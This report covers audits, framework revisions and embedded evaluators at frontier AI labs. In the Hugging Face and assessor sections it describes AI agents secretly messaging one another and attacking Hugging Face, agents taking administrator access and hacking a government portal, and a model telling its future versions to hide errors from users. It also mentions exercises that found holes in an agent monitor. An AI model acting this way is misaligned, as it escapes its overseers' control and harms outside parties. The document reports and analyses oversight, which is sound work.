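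A lab can also set up its own checks before a law requires them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a unit that reports directly to the board. Its head proposes an audit plan for the board to approve. The EU code already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage risk and reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. An internal audit unit could do that job.

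Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, systems and governance. A model audit checks, for example, whether the tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can do. Such an audit requires scarce specialists, may delay a release and goes out of date quickly. A systems audit covers access controls, logs and incident response, and ordinary IT auditors have many of the necessary skills. A governance audit examines who can stop a release and whether concerns reach them. It costs the least and stays valid the longest.

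Only the most expensive audit tests the research itself, while the cheaper ones check the arrangements around it. A board that funds only the cheaper audits could learn that every test report reached the right committee and still not know whether the tests were any good. Audits of models also need to be frequent. Gomez and colleagues cite a pace of about one major model release every 110 days. At that pace, an annual audit would follow about three major releases.

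Alternatively, a lab can bring in outsiders to assess whether it follows its safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) set out three versions of such a review, from minimalist to comprehensive. They point out that whether a lab complies with its framework is a separate question from whether the framework is adequate. A lab with a weak framework could pass easily, while a safer lab could fail because its framework is more demanding.

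| Check | Who checks | What they examine | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit | An independent third party with expertise in model safety | Compliance with the law, and internal controls | The lab; the state and the public see a redacted copy |
| Internal audit | The lab's own unit, outside specialists or both | Anything from policies to test results and code, depending on access | The board |
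| Minimalist compliance review | One of the Big Four accounting firms | Public documents and organisation charts | The lab; the public learns only that a review took place |
| Comprehensive compliance review | A Big Four firm with experts in the field | Internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and code as well | The lab; the public sees a summary, and key stakeholders see more |

The minimalist review would not delay any of the lab's actions, whatever it found. It might reveal that a promised committee does not exist but not that a researcher used a weak set-up, so a lab that chose it could easily end up complying only symbolically. In the comprehensive version, the lab would delay certain actions until it complied in key areas. That would give the reviewer some power over a launch, but it would also give executives a reason to choose an undemanding reviewer.

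Homewood and colleagues expect staff to tell an outside reviewer some things they have not told senior managers, but warn that staff may censor themselves. How openly they speak will depend largely on whether managers can find out who said what. Reviews also cost money and take up staff time, and a reviewer with access to secrets can leak them. Homewood and colleagues suggest tracking which files reviewers read and dividing the work so that no one reviewer sees everything.

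### When the text itself changes

Many of these checks compare a lab's conduct with its safety framework, and labs keep rewriting their frameworks. After a material change, a lab covered by SB 53 has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Signatories of the EU code must add a changelog and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of the change a reader could learn from the accounts developers publish.

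Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions made by seven of the developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, strength or consequences, who was responsible for it, or what the developer would disclose. For each material change, Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

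xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes. Developers properly announced 140 of them. They hinted at another 134, by naming the commitment or its general type without the direction or substance of the change, and did not mention 118 at all. A reader would therefore have missed 30 per cent of the changes completely, and could not have properly identified 64 per cent.

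Zhu also found that, of 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 230 weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Developers added 173 new commitments, so these reductions made up just under half of all changes. Where developers published an account, they failed to announce 70 per cent of the reductions properly, compared with 52 per cent of the improvements.

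Some of the changes would directly affect testers. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up research once gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The later version mentions only a substantial acceleration from historical rates, although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A tester can compare a result with a doubling, but people could dispute whether an acceleration is "substantial", even shortly before a launch. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling access for outside researchers and governments. The next version of its policy left third-party evaluation to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned this.

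These counts depend on some fine judgements. Anthropic's Claude models helped to classify the changes and carried out the reliability checks, and no person other than Zhu classified the changes independently. Human coders would have been preferable, since Anthropic's frameworks are part of the study. Two of the models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was fully or only partly announced, but agreed with Zhu in 94 per cent of cases about whether the developer had pointed to it at all. The results also depend on how finely the documents are divided, as the share without a proper announcement fell from 64 to 49 per cent when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments. The counts are not evidence of an intent to conceal, because the person who writes a changelog may describe the main themes of a revision and overlook the details.

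A justification can satisfy SB 53 without listing what changed. Zhu proposes that developers either list every material change and its direction or publish a redline, which is a copy that marks every edit. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, which contained 86 material changes. A redline does not separate important edits from trivial ones, but an auditor who has the whole text can.

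An auditor who reads only the current framework will accept its standards as normal, even where the lab has weakened them. The safety team should therefore record which version applied to each test and keep a dated copy of it. The auditor can then judge a test from March against the commitments the lab had made at the time.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed before safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He also alleged that the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

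California's two claims against OpenAI rest on laws that apply far beyond AI. One law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing. According to the complaint, the company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. This does not mean that there were 80 confirmed attacks on outsiders.

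Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices, give up any profits from them, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 episodes as one violation, the penalty would be only about $200,000 per defendant. The court might count violations differently, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to its safety team than any fine.

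OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also denied that the company had stonewalled investigators, saying it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe, as Myrow (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. The state disagrees, citing an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June.

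No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI may fairly object to being singled out when other labs have the same problem, but that does not show that it took reasonable precautions. The state has to prove more than that something went wrong. No single document records a lab's culture, so the state's lawyers would need evidence of particular decisions, such as who warned that the test environment was weak, who read the warning and whether anyone postponed a test because of it.

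Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand documents from the other. A settlement before trial could keep much of that account private. Either way, safety researchers at every lab now know that a court may read their dissents and incident reviews. Some will document their concerns more carefully, and others may stop writing them down. A lab that wants candid records will have to tell its staff plainly that it expects them to put their concerns in writing, even those that could embarrass the company.

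## Rules for sharing information with outside evaluators

Outside evaluators need information that a lab would rather keep private in order to investigate its models. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over how they had handled such information. Within two months, both OpenAI and Anthropic had made written agreements with outside evaluators. The agreements differ most in what an ordinary researcher may tell an evaluator without asking first.

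### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems. Much of the evidence was therefore in the company's internal records.

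OpenAI agreed to a limited inquiry by METR, which hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help read the logs. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI staff disagreed about how much the investigators should see. Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR, warned that METR would not get enough access.

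The three investigators initially had two days on site but ended up with six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. More time might have helped the investigators as much as more access.

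Korbak says he communicated with Greenblatt through OpenAI's internal Slack and the encrypted messaging app Signal. His colleague Mikita Balesni was in touch with Greenblatt about something else. Staff at several labs had been discussing new architectures that would let a model reason for longer while writing down less of its reasoning, which would make it harder to monitor. Greenblatt had drafted a proposal for labs to avoid these architectures, and Balesni wrote a similar one. Balesni told The Wall Street Journal that he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that he had OpenAI's authorisation to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed company secrets from the version he sent him.

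### The leak inquiry and the dismissals

On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company was looking for the source of the leak.

OpenAI's security staff asked Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to delete automatically. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies being the leaker. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them. The firings became public on 1 October, when OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company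 procedures.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded on 8 October with a public letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They told the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI that they had followed the "working norms of the time". They denied being the source for The Information and pointed out that the article had damaged their own efforts to get labs to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs. Each of them also faced a separate allegation.

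Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented and the company was still writing its policies "in real time". OpenAI had published its approach to outside assessment a year earlier, but *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) defines such assessments as evaluations of models, which differ from an investigation of the company's own accident. This gives the letter's claim some support, though OpenAI may have had fuller, unpublished rules.

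Balesni and Korbak both say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

Wang, whose case did not involve an evaluator, says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. She had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it never did. Her inbox and the executive's appeared as one on her phone, and she says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem, but that statement does not identify what the problem was.

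OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a statement that Financial Express printed in full. They said an investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns and promised to remain forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They agreed with the letter that labs need an industry-wide commitment to monitorability, and said contracts with outside assessors were almost ready. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link this to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

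### What the public record leaves open

The two accounts can be partly reconciled. OpenAI may have had clear general policies on sensitive information for years while it was still deciding how staff should deal with an outside investigation. A researcher who did what colleagues normally did with outsiders could then have broken a general policy without considering it a breach. But the three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company, so if OpenAI claims they did, one side is wrong.

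OpenAI has not identified the information it says the three mishandled or described the further breach. The three say they never received a written explanation. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo that they say nobody at the company raised with them. The source of The Information's article is unknown. Zvi notes that an employer can have legal and ethical reasons to keep such details private, but an outsider cannot tell from a general statement whether the company enforced a rule fairly or used it as a pretext.

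Ordinary records could settle part of the dispute. An email log might show how many of the executive's messages Wang opened and when. A dated policy would show whether OpenAI had told staff not to use Signal before Korbak used it. Neither side can rely on the deleted messages. Automatic deletion protects a conversation if someone steals a phone, but it also destroyed what might have been the best evidence that the researchers kept the company's secrets.

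OpenAI faced a similar accusation over the dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He says the company told him exactly which action he was fired for, and that this was a pretext for punishing him for taking security concerns to the board. According to Zvi, the specific explanation made OpenAI look worse, and the experience may have influenced how it handled the 2026 case. This is speculation, but a company has an incentive to explain less after an explanation has embarrassed it. The remaining staff then have to guess what is forbidden. A lab could avoid this by always giving dismissed researchers a written reason and letting them decide whether to publish it.

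The three made a similar request on behalf of their former colleagues, urging OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a lab with access to its internal systems or staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such assessors in September 2026, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

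Anthropic acted on the proposal in October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that the company gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic said it excluded model architecture because of the high risk that such details would leak.

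An employee can remember three exceptions without consulting a manual. Because sharing is the default, the rule also covers findings that nobody expected, such as a thousand agents setting up their own message board.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to regulators keeping permanent inspectors in the largest banks. This comparison is somewhat too favorable to Anthropic because, unlike Anthropic, a bank does not choose who inspects it.

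METR has some protection against commercial pressure. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no payment for risk assessments, although companies give it access to models and free use of them. It still needs a lab's permission to do this work, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

Few other evaluators will have this much freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. METR is in the third. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the first.

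These terms came out of negotiations. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the safety or inner workings of AI models. The company said assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. It also said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

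Apollo published the most detailed terms. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers. Zvi quotes the four claims they will assess:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' aims.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
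4. Anyone monitoring a model could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo when sharing it is technically infeasible, poses security risks or involves intellectual property. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

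Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's findings, but it cannot request them simply because a finding is unfavourable.

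Attestation has a legitimate purpose, because one employee may misunderstand an experiment, and publishing the error would be unfair to the company and embarrassing for the assessor. But a company that is free to refuse to attest can keep a true statement out of the report if Apollo has no other evidence for it. Readers should therefore look at how often OpenAI refuses and on what subjects.

The other three agreements are narrower or vaguer. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. A second, wider METR assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope.

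Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. According to Zvi, it cannot publicly share results from models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations plan a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns. Zvi thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work.

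### One worrying result under each set of rules

OpenAI has reported that during training its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions telling future versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A researcher at one of the two labs might notice something similar in a new training run and want to tell an assessor that day, before her managers have decided what it means.

| Assessor | May she tell them? | May they publish it? |
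|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, if she leaves out the three excluded kinds of information | Yes, with narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Yes, if OpenAI has approved her and the result concerns an agreed claim and model; otherwise Apollo must involve OpenAI first | Yes, if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, with redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | Unclear; METR can look for it in the records if it happened in the chosen run | Yes, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
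| Transluce at OpenAI | Only if OpenAI has approved her and the result bears on its alignment tests | Not if the model is for internal use only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear; its staff may notice the behaviour themselves | Perhaps; Goodfire has promised to publish some findings |

The table's "unclear" entries are based on what the organisations have announced, and their contracts may be more specific. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, thought only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all.

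At Anthropic, the researcher's decision becomes difficult if the behaviour involves the model's architecture. Suppose a new design makes the model write down much less of its reasoning, which is why nobody noticed the hidden instructions earlier. She can tell METR that the model left the instructions, but she cannot explain the design that concealed them. Anthropic's most important exception therefore covers the subject that worried Balesni and Korbak at OpenAI. She could still tell METR about the design's effects, for example that the model's written reasoning is a third as long as the previous model's. METR could then test how much harder the model is to monitor without learning how Anthropic built it.

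At OpenAI, the researcher first has to worry about whether she is on the list. If she isn't and writes to Apollo anyway, the company learns that someone has approached the assessors, and probably who. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list and can request statements about things they have learned informally. The finding may therefore still reach the assessors, but more slowly and with less privacy for the researcher. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would avoid this problem.

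She could also go to a public authority, where whistleblower law may protect her, but reporting to an attorney general is a drastic step when the result may turn out to be harmless. Assessors are useful partly because she can ask them whether her worry is reasonable before she accuses anyone.

### The security case and the case for access

OpenAI and Anthropic have good reasons to restrict what outsiders see. A rival could save months of work by learning a leading model's architecture. METR works with both companies, so a careless employee could carry an idea from one to the other. Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR's *Updates* reported two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

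There are also safety reasons to keep some information secret. If one lab showed that an unmonitorable design produced a much better model, others might copy it. The dismissed researchers feared a race to adopt such designs, and Pachocki has warned of one too. Publishing the weaknesses of a lab's monitoring would help anyone who wanted to evade it.

How much risk assessors add depends partly on how many people already know the secret. Suppose each person who knows it has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. If n people know it, the chance of at least one leak is

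1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, telling six assessors raises the chance of a leak from 21 to 26 per cent when 24 employees already know, and from 3 to 9 per cent when only three do. The 1 per cent figure is invented, and assessors may be more or less careful than staff. But the calculation gives a reason to treat a closely held design differently from a training result that dozens of people have already discussed on Slack.

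Critics of OpenAI's agreements argue that the restrictions go well beyond such designs. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, and objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Korbak called Altman's pledge of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He argued that auditing inside a lab works only if the auditors have an employee's access, not if the company hires them for a specific job. Zvi added that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

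Mother Jones makes a similar case and stresses that OpenAI can often approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine is not neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI in a separate dispute, but the terms it criticises match those the assessors announced. The magazine also cites METR's view that outside experimenters should ideally have as much access to code and infrastructure as employees who study similar questions.

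OpenAI responds that there are no standards yet for embedded assessment and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its assurance work, said assessors would have deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Apollo called its pilot an ambitious first step. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticised OpenAI over its safety framework, found the METR assessment extremely narrow but thought the collaborations were reasonable if they lead to broader ones.

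Narrow assessments can be useful. In October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research tried to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year, also in three weeks and with similar results. Neither exercise required the freedom to read everything in the company, but both tested a system that the lab already knew was important. An assessor with a fixed scope is much less likely to find a danger that nobody thought to include in it.

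Security is a strong reason to exempt specific topics, such as architecture, and to make assessors use company hardware. It is a weaker reason to let only a list of approved employees talk to them. A lab that trusts researchers with secrets can usually trust them to remember which ones not to repeat, and it can train everyone in the exceptions. OpenAI might reply that employees make mistakes about what is confidential, and the summer's events would lend that some support. It could then keep a list for conversations about architecture and let anyone discuss a model's behaviour. Sharing Slack messages is harder, because a single channel may contain test results, personal matters and design secrets. The lab could start by giving assessors access to the channels where staff discuss safety incidents.

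### Whether staff have stopped talking

Korbak and others who were dismissed warned that their dismissals would make former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak later told The Wall Street Journal that he was hearing from people at OpenAI who were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is weak evidence because he is a party to the dispute and did not name them, though frightened employees are unlikely to give their names to a newspaper.

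Soon after the dismissals, Zvi observed that people at OpenAI had not commented on them. Some had been outspoken before. Korbak himself had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that it allowed him to say so. Staff may have stayed silent out of fear, to respect their colleagues' privacy, or on legal advice. The Journal's account, written after the October letter, mentions no resignations over the dismissals.

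The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict outside auditors. OpenAI kept working with METR, but the November terms are narrower than the access Altman had promised. Balesni says that in the week he left, auditors were already negotiating for small improvements in access. The company may therefore have been heading towards narrow terms before it dismissed anyone.

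An embedded assessor could find out more by recording how many employees approach it uninvited each month, and by privately asking a random sample of staff whether they would feel safe doing so. The private answers matter more, because few approaches could mean that staff have nothing to report. Under Apollo's terms, though, OpenAI chooses whom the assessor may interview, so the assessor would need the company's help even to draw that sample.

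## A worked oversight plan for a team of forty

In this illustrative plan, the lab, the team and every figure without a named source are imaginary. The team has forty people: a head, four group leads, 30 researchers and five engineers. In an average week they start 120 test runs, finish two reports and propose seven hazardous experiments.

### Who decides and who checks

| What the lab oversees | Control | Who decides | Who checks, and whom they report to |
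|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models and their weights | Compliance check | The security manager | An operations specialist, who reports to the head of internal audit |
| Handling of secrets | Compliance check | The security manager, using a short written list of excluded topics | The same specialist |
| Hazardous experiments | Compliance check before each one | The containment reviewer, who reports to the head of security | Internal audit, which samples his approvals and reports to the board |
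| Quality and honesty of results | Peer review | The researcher and her group lead | Two researchers from other groups, who report to the team's head and put a copy in the release file |
| Advice on releases | Both | The team's head signs the advice; a committee of executives decides on the launch | Internal audit, which confirms that the file is complete and reports to the board |

The plan uses compliance checks for access, secrets and hazardous experiments because security staff know most of the precautions in advance, and a theft or an escape may be impossible to undo. The rule on secrets lets researchers discuss anything with approved evaluators except the listed topics, much like Anthropic's agreement with METR.

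Peers review the results because only another tester can judge whether a model lacked an ability or never had a fair chance to show it. They also review release advice, which needs the same judgement, and an auditor confirms that the file contains every run, the reviewers' comments and any dissent. The committee may launch the model against the team's advice if it adds its reasons to the file.

The table has no row for independence from commercial pressure because that depends on whom the checkers answer to. None of them answers to the executive responsible for the launch. But the peer reviewers answer to the team's head, who may feel the same pressure, so their comments also go into a file he cannot edit.

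The lab could hire its own auditors, who might not seem independent, or use an outside firm, which would need to see many of the lab's secrets. The plan adopts the mixture that Gomez and colleagues favour, in which an employee runs the audits and brings in outside specialists for the technical ones. Gomez and colleagues also warn that auditors who come from a safety team may end up checking controls they recently helped to design, so the plan makes them wait a year before auditing their old team.

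In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) suggests that internal auditors could also receive whistleblowers' reports, but warns that senior managers can capture the auditors. The plan therefore lets only the board appoint or dismiss the head of audit, though this won't help unless the board wants to hear bad news.

A researcher can appeal any decision about her conduct or experiments to a panel of three, made up of a researcher elected by the team, a manager from another department and an outside chair appointed by the board. The panel answers in writing within five working days. It can overturn a finding that she broke a rule. If the containment reviewer has refused an experiment, the panel cannot approve it but can ask a second engineer to review the design.

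### What the plan costs

Suppose the lab first introduces every check that anyone proposes, and each person spends three hours a week on them. The team of forty then spends 120 hours a week on checks, which is the working time of three full-time researchers.

| Task | Hours a week at first | Hours a week after cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox checklists | 20 | 20 |
| Release files | 12 | 12 |
| Access lists | 6 | 6 |
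| Yearly training, averaged over the weeks | 4 | 4 |
| Approval of messages to outside evaluators | 16 | 6 |
| Records of test runs | 24 | 4 |
| Managers' signatures on test reports | 18 | 0 |
| Weekly activity reports | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 52 |

The lab should first drop the weekly activity reports, which take half an hour of each person's week and which nobody checks against a rule. It should then drop the managers' signatures, since two researchers from other groups already read each report. Next, it can have the computing cluster record the settings of each run, which cuts the work from 12 minutes to two. Finally, it can require approval only for messages to evaluators that touch an excluded topic, instead of for every message. The remaining checks take 1.3 hours per person.

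Peer review also takes time, although managers rarely see it on a timesheet. If two reviewers each spend six hours on each of two reports a week, they use 24 hours. A monthly 90-minute meeting of the whole team averages 14 hours a week. If eight newcomers arrive each year and each needs four hours of mentoring a week for six months, that averages another 16. The total is 54 hours a week, slightly more than the remaining checks take.

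Outside the team, the containment reviewer and the operations specialist also need 20 hours a week each, and an auditor needs eight. These 48 hours bring the plan's total to 154 hours a week, or nearly four full-time people. Before the cuts, the total would have been 222 hours.

Without a rule for removing checks, the total will rise again. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports that researchers studying safety paperwork on building sites found new requirements easy to add after an incident but hard to remove. Managers often responded to one serious event with a blanket rule that also covered work without the same risk. Under the plan, any check the lab adds after an incident lapses after a year unless someone makes a case for renewing it.

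Staff can also nominate checks for removal. In 2017 Hawaii Pacific Health, a hospital group, started a programme called "Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff", and by late 2018 it had approved 87 requests from nurses and doctors to drop documentation tasks, as For The Record reports. Staff found plenty to cut, but the count doesn't measure how much time they saved or whether patients were any less safe. RMIT's *Decluttering occupational health and safety management systems* warns that removing such tasks without evidence is risky.

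A trial period with fewer checks can provide that evidence for common faults, but not for rare disasters. If one experiment in a thousand would escape without the sandbox checklist, a team that abolishes the checklist and runs 350 experiments a year still has a 70 per cent chance of a year without an escape. The lab should instead judge the checklist by whether it finds faults planted in a sandbox.

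### How many departures are too many

At 20 per cent attrition, eight of the forty leave in an average year. Chance alone makes some years worse. If each person leaves with probability 0.2, independently of the others, the chance that at least twelve leave is

P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(40, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 12 to 40

where X is the number of leavers and C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from forty. The answer is 8.75 per cent, or about one year in eleven. A manager who loses twelve people in a year may have done nothing wrong.

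A good year proves just as little. Suppose bad oversight has raised the real rate to 30 per cent.

| Alarm | Chance of an alarm at 20% attrition | Chance of an alarm at 30% attrition |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more leavers | 9% | 56% |
| 14 or more leavers | 2% | 30% |

An alarm set at twelve departures a year misses the problem in 44 per cent of years. Setting it at fourteen avoids most false alarms, but the alarm then misses the problem in 70 per cent of years. Counting departures over two years helps, because if the lab refills its vacancies, the chance of 24 or more at the 20 per cent rate is only about 2 per cent. By then, though, the team may have lost the people it most wanted to keep.

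These figures also depend on the normal attrition rate. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, reported that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits stayed at least two years, compared with 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. If people leave at a steady rate, yearly attrition is one minus the square root of that share: about 11 per cent at Anthropic, 12 at DeepMind, 18 at OpenAI and 20 at Meta. At Anthropic's rate, a team of forty would lose eight or more people in only 5 per cent of years, so eight departures, which the plan treats as ordinary, would be a warning sign there. SignalFire's figures cover whole companies and only each recruit's first two years, so a safety team needs its own baseline.

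People also don't leave independently of each other. In May 2024 Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left, two of whom OpenAI had reportedly fired. In June 2026 John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

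Years with many departures are more common when people leave in clusters. If the forty consisted of 20 pairs who always left together, the average would be the same, but twelve or more people would leave in 20 per cent of years instead of 9 per cent. An overseer can also learn things from a cluster that the yearly total doesn't show, so three resignations from one group in the month after an executive overruled it deserve an investigation, even in a year when only seven people leave.

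Nolan also reports ratios of arrivals to departures, which the data company Zeki compiled from public information. In 2025 the ratio was 22 to 1 at Anthropic, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta. DeepMind's fell from 12 to 1 in 2023 to about 2 to 1 by the third quarter of 2026. These ratios depend on hiring as well as departures. A team that loses eight people and hires 24 has a ratio of 3 to 1. If it loses eight again the next year but hires only eight, the ratio falls to 1 to 1 even though departures haven't increased. An overseer should therefore track arrivals and departures separately.

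### Signs that appear earlier

Exit interviews can show why people left, but companies often conduct them badly. For *Don't Just Say Goodbye; It Doesn't Have to End This Way*, Johns and Singer surveyed 57 Australian personnel specialists. Most of the specialists' employers held exit interviews, and 87.5 per cent of those held them on the employee's last day. Of the specialists who answered a question about results, 61 per cent knew of no change resulting from the interviews. Johns and Singer found respondents through personal contacts, so the percentages may not be typical.

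In earlier research, people leaving a job first mentioned pay and career opportunities, which offend nobody. A month later, they were more likely to mention personality clashes and supervisors they did not respect. Under the plan, an interviewer from outside the lab speaks to leavers a month after their last day and again after six months. She reports common themes to the board twice a year, without names. With eight leavers a year, she may have to wait until several people give the same reason before reporting it, so that their former managers can't guess who said what.

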